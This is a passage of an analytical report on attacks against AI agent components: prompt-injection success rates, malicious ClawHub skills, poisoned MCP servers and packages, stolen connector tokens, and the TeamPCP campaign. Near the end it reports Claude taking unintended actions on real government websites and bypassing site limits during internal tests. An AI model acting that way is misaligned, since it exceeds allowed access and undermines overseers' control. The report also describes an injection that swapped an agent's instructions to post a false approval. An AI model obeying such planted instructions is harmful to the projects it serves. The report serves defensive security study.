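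Success rates also depend on how studies judge success and treat failed runs. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.6% when a language model judged success and 15.4% when fixed rules judged the same attacks. MCPTox excludes invalid outputs from its totals, whereas Qu and colleagues count crashed runs as unsuccessful attacks. In their test of Codex with GPT-5.4, 61% of runs crashed and the success rate was 11.6%. Excluding the crashes would raise it to about 30%.

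Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because the attacks, settings and judging stay the same. The gap between Fable 5 and Nova Pro is therefore good evidence about those two models. It is much harder to say whether a model that scores 20% on one benchmark is safer than a model that scores 30% on another.

### What a 10% rate means over many attempts

A 10% success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

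| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Real attempts are not independent, because they share the same model, the same settings and often nearly the same hostile text. Suppose that 10 out of 100 different attacks always work against a certain agent and the other 90 never do. The average success rate is 10%, but repeating any one attack gives the same result every time.

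Skill-Inject contains some evidence that repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out plainly destructive instructions in 15.9% of single runs. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 58% of the time, but the actual figures were 19.4% and 16.7% in two experiments with five varied attempts. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different sets of attacks and different judges. Results were close to independent in *On Task, Off Track* (2026), which tested hostile text in material that agents read while working. One type of attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 13.7% of the time on the first try and 32.4% of the time within three tries, compared with the 36% expected if the tries were independent.

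Attackers can also learn from a failure and change their approach, which makes later attempts more likely to work. But a user who notices one strange action may remove the component, which makes all later attempts fail.

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill may not need to try any target more than once. If 1,000 organisations install the skill and it works on 10% of them on average, the attacker can expect about 100 victims, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the actual number could be far from 100 if they all use the same model and settings, because the skill might then work on nearly all of them or almost none. An attacker who will take any victim can accept that risk more easily than one who wants to break into a particular water company.

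## How common are malicious components in public marketplaces?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 17%. The highest figures come from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, in early 2026, when a few accounts were flooding it with malware. Nearly all the surveys count skills, so much less is known about plugins, connectors and MCP servers. The surveys also leave out established integration libraries.

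### The ClawHavoc campaign

On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi announced that it had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to what appears to be a single campaign, which the company named ClawHavoc. At about the same time, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) described skills that installed malware. Snyk credits OpenSourceMalware with documenting the first coordinated campaign, then known to involve just over 30 skills.

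At least 111 of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities, while others imitated Google Workspace tools or had names one typing error away from ClawHub's own software. The documentation told the reader to install an extra program before using the skill, and that program was the malware, so the attackers did not need to find a flaw in OpenClaw. *ClawHavoc*, by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, argues that even skilled engineers were vulnerable because they routinely install helper programs to get AI tools working.

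On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, documents, keys for logging in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users received a program that could record their keystrokes. One skill outside the main campaign was presented as a weather tool but copied OpenClaw's settings file, which holds keys to paid AI services. Antiy CERT concludes that the attackers wanted money and mainly sought cryptocurrency and developers' credentials.

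Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's history and by 5 February had found 1,184 malicious packages, all from just 12 accounts. Two of those accounts had uploaded 677 and 390 packages, together 90% of the total. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and on 31 January alone seven accounts uploaded 386. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that this was easy because a publisher needed only a text file and an account more than a week old, and ClawHub did not verify anyone's identity. The 12 accounts may therefore belong to fewer than 12 people.

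Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 malicious packages cannot be turned into a share of the marketplace. Most of those packages were no longer among the 3,498 skills left on ClawHub after a large clean-up, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives 34%, is misleading.

### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub's maintainers first removed malicious skills by hand. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a feature that automatically hides a skill when more than a set number of users (initially three) report it. Antiy CERT called these steps necessary but far from sufficient. When it published its report, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available.

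OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to scan every skill on ClawHub:

1. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.
2. If VirusTotal has no verdict, ClawHub uploads the whole skill. A tool based on Google's Gemini model then summarises what the skill does, including any instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour.
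3. ClawHub approves skills that the tool judges benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
4. It repeats the scan daily in case a harmless skill has become malicious.

OpenClaw conceded that this was "not a silver bullet", and VirusTotal missed most of the malicious skills in the scanner tests by Guo and colleagues.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that scanning had not blocked. Two used the same fake installation step as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them. A third was still available in mid-May, although another security company had exposed it in March.

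The remaining two skills exploited the agent's normal work. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator profit from a new token. A malware scanner may miss such skills because they don't need to install anything harmful. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

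Too many warnings can also be a problem. *Context Matters* (2026) found that the marketplaces' own scanners rated 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. According to the paper, such high shares mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms. Users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on nearly half the skills on ClawHub.

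### Vulnerable skills are not necessarily malicious

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, such as a password left in its text, while a malicious skill was designed by its author to cause harm. Surveys find far more vulnerable skills than malicious ones, and news coverage and company headlines sometimes confuse the two.

Liu, Wang and colleagues carried out the first large survey, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills stored on GitHub. They removed duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages and skills whose code had disappeared, which left 31,132. Of these, 26.1% had at least one vulnerability.

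The researchers used "vulnerability" to cover deliberate malware, careless programming and risky patterns such as overly broad access to files, because their software could not reliably tell them apart. The highest rate, 67.4%, was among skills for security testing, which often need risky functions to work. The 26.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many authors meant harm.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that 5.2% of skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A team that included several of the same researchers examined the same two sites a month later and confirmed malicious behaviour in only 0.16% of skills, which casts doubt on the earlier figure (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). The team also tested Cisco's Skill Scanner and estimated that at most 1.1% of the skills it flagged were malicious.

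In February 2026, Snyk surveyed 3,984 skills, and human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. Snyk's headline reads "1467 Malicious Payloads", but that figure counts skills with any security flaw, or 36.8% of the total. Of those, 534 had a critical flaw. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* mentions another Snyk figure, 283 skills that exposed credentials, which were also flawed but not necessarily malicious.

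### Comparing the malicious shares

Liu, Chen and colleagues set the strictest standard of proof. They began with 98,380 skills and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They searched the code for suspicious patterns and used a language model to check the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in a sealed test environment containing fake credentials. In this step, 762 skills did something suspicious.
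3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The marketplaces later removed all 157. A single actor had published 85 of them, or 54.1%, each imitating a different brand.

The table compares this survey with others that counted malicious skills. ESET, a security company, scanned skills from several popular repositories.

| Survey | Marketplace and date in 2026 | Basis for calling a skill malicious | Malicious skills | Share |
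|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February | Audit, with every finding checked by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February | Continued scanning | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, 5 February | Scanner, then human review | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| ESET | Popular repositories, March to May | Blocked by ESET's systems | Over 3,000 of almost 900,000 | About 0.33% |
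| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | Harmful behaviour when run, then two human reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Two other estimates are harder to compare. The security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026), written for the security company Straiker, puts the share on ClawHub at around 5%, but that figure also includes "grey area" skills, such as those that ask for excessive permissions.

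One campaign, ClawHavoc, accounts for most of the gap between 11.9% and 0.16%. Without its 335 skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the rate on the two index sites. Removing the largest actor from those sites would cut their rate from 0.16% to 0.07%. A publisher who uploads hundreds of near-identical skills can therefore change a marketplace's rate within a day while barely changing the number of distinct attacks.

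The reported rate also depends on the standard of proof. Snyk's scanner flagged possible malicious code in 5.3% of ClawHub skills, nearly three times the share that its reviewers confirmed. ClawHub's clean-up may explain part of the difference between Koi's and Snyk's figures, since maintainers were removing skills in the days between the two surveys. Koi's later figure could overstate the share of malicious skills among those users could still install, because its count of 824 may include skills that had already been removed.

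The 0.16% figure is probably too low. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer or needed particular conditions to act would have seemed harmless. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classified 93.2% of that sample as dormant malware. If that proportion held for all 4,130, about 4% of the 98,380 skills would be malicious.

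However, another result in the paper makes this hard to accept. Of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but that reviewers did not confirm as malicious, more than 300 were harmless tools, yet the sample implies only about 200 harmless tools among all 4,130. Based on the paper's results, the true share on those sites could be anywhere between 0.16% and 4%.

Many of these analysts have a commercial interest, which seems to have affected their headlines more than their counts. Koi, Snyk, Straiker and ESET sell products that check AI components or protect against them, and Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own. Liu, Chen and their colleagues, who work at universities, produced the lowest figure. But ESET's figure is also low, and Koi's list of malicious skills is public, so others can check it.

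### Later surveys

Between March and May 2026, the number of different skills ESET's systems had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000 (ESET, 2026). The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to 0.33%, but marketplaces did not necessarily become safer, because ESET may have started scanning larger collections of mostly harmless skills.

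ESET also defines "malicious" broadly. It blocked one skill that used a customer's key to process video because the author could later change the instructions to steal the key. It also counted tools for simulating attacks, which security teams can use legitimately. Neither example shows that someone planted a skill to steal from the person who installed it. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026), which reported the findings the day after ESET published them on 8 July, correctly notes that attackers may plant such skills for unsuspecting users or offer them openly to other criminals. Only planting them for unsuspecting users is a supply-chain attack, and ESET's total does not separate the two.

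Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) covered ClawHub in April, using the company's own scanner. It warns of a newer type of malicious skill that does harm through the functions it openly offers, much like the fake financial adviser Unit 42 found. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) studied three marketplaces in June and used only the text of each skill for both automated detection and human review. Checking the text can catch hostile instructions that stay dormant in a 60-second test, but it doesn't show what a skill does when it runs.

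The most recent survey, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), scanned 6,309 skills on skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August. It excluded the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody uses. This makes the sample more relevant to ordinary users, but its rates cannot be applied to either marketplace as a whole.

Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study of MCP servers that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and signs of poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5%. These figures should not be added to the skill counts, because a suspicious description does not prove malicious intent.

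### What these counts cannot show

A survey of listings counts a skill that nobody installs the same as one with thousands of users. Snyk's scanner found no malicious code in the top 100 skills on skills.sh, so people who choose only well-known skills may face a much lower risk than the overall rate suggests.

Download counts don't reliably show how many people installed a package. The 60 malicious packages that Antiy CERT found still online had 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills up the listings, so the number of people who installed those packages could be much smaller.

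A typical ClawHavoc skill could infect a computer only if the user or the agent followed its false setup instructions after installation, and security software might then have blocked the malware. Snyk says it does not assume that every malicious skill led to a successful attack. Antiy CERT reports that malicious skills had infected Windows and Mac users by 30 January, but it gives no number of victims and labels the timeline containing this claim as AI-generated.

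The number of thefts is unknown. Antiy CERT advises anyone who installed a malicious skill to delete it and replace all passwords and tokens connected to OpenClaw.

### Were any victims infrastructure operators?

Koi, Antiy CERT, Snyk, ESET and Liu, Chen and colleagues do not identify any victim organisations, including infrastructure operators. They studied what marketplaces offered, not who installed it, so this is weak evidence that operators were unaffected.

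The disguises suggest that most of the attackers had other targets. Fake trading tools and YouTube utilities would attract individuals, although the 17 skills that imitated Google Workspace tools could appeal to office staff in any sector. The largest actor on the two index sites imitated brands from 15 industries, including finance and healthcare, but there is no evidence that those companies installed the skills.

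Two of the 157 skills contained addresses of the kind used inside private networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues think this may indicate plans to move from the first infected computer to others, which would be stage three of the chain. They do not report that anyone did so or say whose networks the addresses belonged to.

An attacker who wants only cryptocurrency may still end up with an operator's credentials. If an engineer at a water company installed a fake trading tool on a work laptop, Atomic Stealer could take the keys to the company's servers along with the engineer's cryptocurrency wallet. The marketplace surveys would miss this theft because they count only malicious skills. Finding such a case would require installation records from the marketplace or an investigation by the company.

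## Who has attacked agent components, and what did they gain?

Attackers who target AI systems usually go after the components around a model, not the model itself, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026). The report draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Google's analysts found that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", while attackers increasingly target skills and the connectors that bring in outside data. Attackers also put hostile code in popular integration libraries.

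Google claims only that attackers had found no breakthrough method for getting past the core security of frontier models. An attacker who steals a connector's token doesn't need such a method. The claim is also consistent with the experiments in which hostile text often changed an agent's behaviour. Google sells frontier models and so has a reason to place the weakness elsewhere, but the public record mostly supports its view. In at least four of the five cases below, the attacker did not have to influence a model.

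Google's examples are malicious OpenClaw skills and the criminal group TeamPCP's compromise of LiteLLM, an integration library. The table covers five other cases, and its last column gives the furthest of the five stages each one reached. At stage 2 a component serves the attacker, and at stage 3 the attacker has wider office or cloud access.

| Case | Component | Attacker | Victims | Gain | Furthest stage |
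|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Connector tokens held by a sales chat agent | Unidentified group, labelled UNC6395 | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Customer records, some email, and any credentials in them | 3 |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | MCP server for sending email | The package's publisher | Unknown number of users | Copies of users' emails | 2 |
| PromptMink, September 2025 to April 2026 | Software packages for cryptocurrency projects | Probably Famous Chollima, a North Korean group | Two known users | Credentials, including access to cryptocurrency wallets | 2 |
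| Vercel, April 2026 | Connector of an AI tool, Context.ai | Unidentified | Vercel and some of its customers | Internal access and customers' stored settings | 3 |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | Editor extension | Unidentified | At most 5,000 users | Details of users' computers | 2 |

### Stolen connector tokens: Drift and Vercel

Attackers got furthest in the two cases involving stolen connector tokens. In both, the victims were using a genuine product, and the attacker compromised its supplier.

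Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to each customer's account with Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott.

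Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's advisory on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A Google analyst explained in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that one token stolen from Salesloft was enough to obtain the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers automated the copying, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

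The attackers probably wanted credentials more than the customer records. Larsen and colleagues concluded this because the attackers searched the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Any of these could have given access to other systems, but the advisory describes no later break-in that used them.

Salesloft's first warning understated the problem by indicating that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google confirmed that the attackers had used stolen tokens against a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts.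 A customer who followed only the first advice could have left the attackers with working tokens for another week.

Drift's use of AI made little difference to the attack. The attackers did not need to manipulate the chat agent, and they could have done the same with tokens from an ordinary scheduling tool. The case is still relevant to agents because their connectors rely on the same kind of token.

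Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, suffered a similar breach through a much smaller supplier. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used and that had authorised access to Google Workspace accounts. The trouble at Context.ai began with a malware infection in about February 2026, according to Trend Micro. The attacker then moved through several systems:

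1. The attacker used the compromise of Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account gave access to the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, the attacker entered Vercel's internal systems and read settings that customers had stored for their applications.

Vercel calls these settings "non-sensitive" because customers had not marked them as sensitive. They could still include database passwords and access keys, so Vercel advised customers to replace them. It first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more.

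This breach could have led to another supply-chain attack, because Vercel publishes software packages on npm. Vercel checked the packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering. It declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026. Vercel also warned that the wider compromise of Context.ai may have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations.

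### Planted components: postmark-mcp, PromptMink and the Cursor extension

In September 2025 Koi announced what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had copied the genuine server's code from GitHub and put it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher.

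This closely resembles the tool updates that Kan and colleagues later tested. The agent sent the email as asked and had no reason to report a problem. The emails could contain password resets, invoices and internal documents, any of which might help an attacker gain further access. There is no public evidence that the publisher used them.

The number of victims is also unknown. Users downloaded the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi guessed that 20% of those downloads were in active use, which it took to mean about 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. On that basis, 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day would have gone to the publisher. The estimate is weak because one organisation can download a package many times, and an older copy would not have contained the hostile line. When Koi contacted the publisher, the only response was to delete the package from npm, which left installed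 copies in place.

PromptMink was a much longer campaign. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the security company ReversingLabs, counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months. The attackers gave some packages working functions for cryptocurrency projects and boasted in the documentation of how well they performed. These packages relied on credential-stealing packages from the same attackers. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October 2025, the attackers republished its code under a new name that day.

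Early versions of the malware looked for files likely to contain credentials. In February 2026 the attackers began giving themselves remote access to some victims' computers, and by late March they could copy entire software projects.

Pezo found two users, both connected with AI agents. In January, an agent called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that one of the packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency token. On 28 February, someone added the same package to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent. The project's records list Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author of that change. The trading agent then ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers a way into users' wallets. Pezo does not report how much money they took, if any.

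Pezo also argues that the attackers designed their packages to appeal to coding agents and had more success with agents than with people. The boastful documentation makes the first claim plausible, but two cases are too few to establish the second. A human developer who chose one of the packages might never have said so publicly. We also can't tell from the co-author label whether Claude or the person working with it picked the package.

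The extension in Cursor's marketplace was the end of one attack and the start of another. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company that helped it train and run models. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025.
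2. A small number of these records contained credentials. The attacker used them to enter some of Cursor's online business tools, and copied archived source code, support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
3. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of the Claude Code extension on the system that delivers extensions to Cursor's users.

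The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received them. Open VSX, the public registry where Cursor gets its extensions, never contained the malware, so a user who checked there would have found nothing wrong.

Users who installed the extension probably lost less than the word "backdoor" suggests. The extension sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's name and the names of stored settings. It also tried to let the attacker log in remotely, but according to Cursor's *Security notice*, this would have failed on most machines because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. Cursor has an interest in playing down the damage, but it still told affected users to replace their credentials. Its first notice named one altered version of the extension and the November update named two, so a security team that searched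 its records only for the first could have missed some computers.

For these users, the evidence ends at stage two. The attacker gained wider access inside Cursor, but got in with a supplier's leaked key and did not need a compromised component. Copies of old agent sessions were also a source of credentials. Fewer than 0.05% of users had sessions in the stolen data, but those sessions were enough to get the attacker into Cursor's business tools.

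### Criminal and state motives

PromptMink is the only one of the five cases with a published link to a state. Pezo attributes it to Famous Chollima because the attackers' targets, hosting service, server layout and persistence matched the group's earlier work. Other criminals could imitate some of these habits, but PromptMink also overlapped with several campaigns that researchers had already tied to North Korea.

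Famous Chollima appears to want money, as ordinary criminals do. The Hacker News (2026) describes a related campaign in which the group set up fake companies, including one registered in Florida, and invited developers to job interviews with coding tests that installed malware. That campaign also mainly targeted people who work with cryptocurrency.

The criminal groups are less selective. The attackers behind ClawHavoc wanted cryptocurrency and developers' credentials from anyone who installed their skills. TeamPCP made money from stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Through such partnerships, a stolen password could pass to someone with a particular interest in its owner, so the original thief's motive is a poor guide to how the password will be used.

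State-backed groups may be more dangerous to a particular operator because they can wait longer. Famous Chollima maintained some of its packages for months and replaced them whenever npm removed them. A group that patient could try to get a component into one chosen utility. By March 2026, PromptMink could also steal source code, which a government might want for purposes other than making money. There is no evidence that North Korea used it for such purposes.

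Google's May assessment describes Chinese and North Korean groups using AI to look for software flaws. This is separate from attacks on agent components, because the AI belongs to the attacker. Some attackers experimented with a Claude Code skill that contained more than 85,000 past security flaws, but it was their own research tool and they did not plant it on anyone's computer.

The motives in the other cases are uncertain. The people behind a Telegram channel repeatedly claimed responsibility for the Drift theft, but they seemed to know only what they had read in public reports. Google analyst Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence linking the theft to any known group. Vercel considers its attacker "highly sophisticated" because of the attacker's speed and knowledge of its products, but that description could fit skilled criminals as well as a state.

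### Did any victim run an essential service?

None of the victims named in these accounts is known to have lost an essential service such as water, power or healthcare, and no account describes an attacker reaching control systems. This is only modestly reassuring, because most of the victims are anonymous.

Drift is the most uncertain case, because Google's advisory does not name the more than 700 affected organisations, which could easily include a utility or a bank. A different Salesforce campaign earlier in 2025 gives some idea of how such a breach might affect them. Attackers telephoned employees and tricked them into connecting a malicious app to their company's Salesforce account. Krebs on Security lists the airline Qantas and the insurer Allianz Life among the victims. Both work in sectors that governments often treat as national infrastructure, but the reported harm was data theft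 and extortion, with no mention of cancelled flights or unpaid claims.

Neither of the companies named in the Vercel case, Vercel and Context.ai, runs physical infrastructure, but Vercel's customers could include infrastructure operators that host a website or billing portal there. An attacker with such an operator's database password might be able to take customer records or disrupt online payments. The attacker would still need a route from there to OT, and Vercel's account gives no sign of one.

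Both known uses of PromptMink were in cryptocurrency projects. There is no public list of who installed postmark-mcp or the altered Claude Code extension. The extension is the more worrying of the two for infrastructure operators, because software developers in any sector might use it and their computers often hold keys to important systems.

Defenders caused most of the interruptions that did occur. Salesforce blocked Drift from connecting to its platform. Cursor took its extension marketplace offline and disabled other services "well beyond what the evidence required" while it investigated. These measures resemble the precautionary pipeline shutdown described earlier, on a much smaller scale. Cursor's users temporarily lost some features of a code editor, but an operator that relied on agents for billing or scheduling might face a harder choice about whether to shut them down.

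### Unintended access by developers' own agents

AI developers' own agents also reached outside systems in 2026 without any attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These incidents show that an agent with internet access can reach government systems, and a compromised agent with the same access presumably could too. But they are not evidence that an adversary has used an agent this way, because nobody had tampered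 with a component or stolen a credential.

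## How far did the TeamPCP campaign spread?

In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP tampered with four software products in nine days and stole credentials from organisations that used the products. The European Commission was among the victims. Only one of the four, LiteLLM, is an agent component, and the attackers who breached the Commission did not get in through it.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a running record by Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, reports that TeamPCP emerged in late 2025 and sells access to other criminals. Google tracks the group as UNC6780.

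| Product | What it does | Why users trusted it | Date of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Checks software for known security flaws | A popular security tool from Aqua Security | 19 March, and again on 22 March |
| KICS | Checks the files that configure cloud systems for unsafe settings | A security tool from Checkmarx | 23 March |
| LiteLLM | Connects an application to language models from many companies | A standard library with millions of downloads a day | 24 March |
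| Telnyx Python kit | Connects a program to Telnyx's phone and messaging services | The supplier's own software | 27 March |

### How the attackers got into Trivy

Many companies run Trivy inside a build pipeline, an automated system that tests, packages and publishes their software. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* explains that any change to the code of Trivy's GitHub add-on will run in every pipeline that refers to it, with full access to that pipeline's credentials. The attackers could therefore reach all of these pipelines with one change.

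Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole a powerful access token.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked.
3. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the GitHub add-on to malicious code.
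4. About three hours later, the team found the attack and began removing the malicious files.
5. On 22 March, the attackers returned, published two more malicious copies and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

A company that requested an old, familiar version of the add-on by its label could therefore receive the attackers' code. The scan still gave its usual results, so staff had little reason to suspect anything.

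Aqua says it contained the 19 March attack at 20:38 UTC, but its list of affected products shows that the add-on remained unsafe until 05:40 the next morning. A company that checked only the first three hours could have missed a theft. Robert (2026), a critical review of Aqua's response, argues that the incomplete replacement of credentials falsely reassured users for 18 days, and that Aqua took 13 days after the attack to publish enough detail to act on. Aqua found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, but Robert points out that the company had published no outside audit to support this.

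### Did an AI agent make the first break-in?

The claim that an AI agent broke into Trivy comes from *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity. Hackerbot-claw was a GitHub account that described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". From 21 February it attacked at least seven software projects. Sharma concluded that the account stole Trivy's token on 28 February and used it 19 minutes later to vandalise the project.

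But someone else had probably stolen the token already. McCarthy says the claim about hackerbot-claw is false and attributes the theft to the account MegaGame10418, which attacked Trivy on 27 February. He quotes Aqua's own review, which found that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the other activity. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* also describes hackerbot-claw as testing credentials that an attacker already had.

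It is less clear whether the two accounts had different owners. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* links them and reports that the attacker used the OpenClaw agent to find targets. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert issued on 2 July, lists signs of TeamPCP activity, including a web domain that Sharma had tied to hackerbot-claw. This could mean that TeamPCP and hackerbot-claw were connected, or only that the list is broad.

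An AI agent may therefore have helped choose targets, but there is little evidence that one made the first break-in by itself. The only evidence that the account was autonomous is its own description, and even if that were true, the agent would have been the attacker's tool.

In another project, Hackerbot-claw attacked an AI agent, Claude Code, which reviewed proposed changes. It replaced the project's instructions for Claude with instructions to alter the project and post a false approval. According to Sharma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts and refused. The project had also denied Claude the tools it would have needed to make the changes.

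### How stolen credentials led to LiteLLM

The attackers' route into KICS is poorly documented. Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP's Five-Day Siege* (2026) attributes the whole series of attacks to one stolen token and estimates that KICS was unsafe for about four hours on 23 March. Aqua describes the KICS attack as a parallel compromise and mistakenly calls KICS one of its own products.

The link from Trivy to LiteLLM is clearer. Developers build LiteLLM into applications so that they can switch between models without rewriting their code. Its maker used Trivy to check LiteLLM for security flaws before each release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why this check exposed the company, which they run:

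- The scan shared an environment with the rest of the build pipeline, so a compromised scanner could reach credentials meant for other steps.
- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
- The pipeline did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it accepted the malicious one.

The attackers apparently copied the publishing credentials during a scan. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They did not alter LiteLLM's code on GitHub, so a developer who inspected it there would have found nothing wrong. The malicious versions searched any computer that ran them for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.

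LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes Trivy as the suspected origin of the attack on it, and the company hired Google's Mandiant to confirm this. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), an update for the SANS Internet Storm Center, reports that Datadog, another security company, also traced the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx to Trivy. As in most of the earlier cases, the attackers did not need to influence a model.

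### The European Commission breach

The European Commission hosts its public websites, and those of other EU bodies, in Amazon's cloud. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers got into the Commission's cloud through Trivy. The Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through normal software updates. The intrusion also began on the day of the Trivy attack and targeted the same kind of cloud credentials.

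CERT-EU's account gives these dates:

- **19 March:** The attackers obtained a key that gave them control over Amazon accounts belonging to the Commission. They searched for more credentials that day.
- **24 March:** The Commission's security staff received alerts about possible misuse of the account and unusually heavy network traffic.
- **25 March:** The Commission notified CERT-EU and shut off the attackers' access.
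- **27 March:** The Commission announced the breach.
- **28 March:** ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to release data, published the stolen files.

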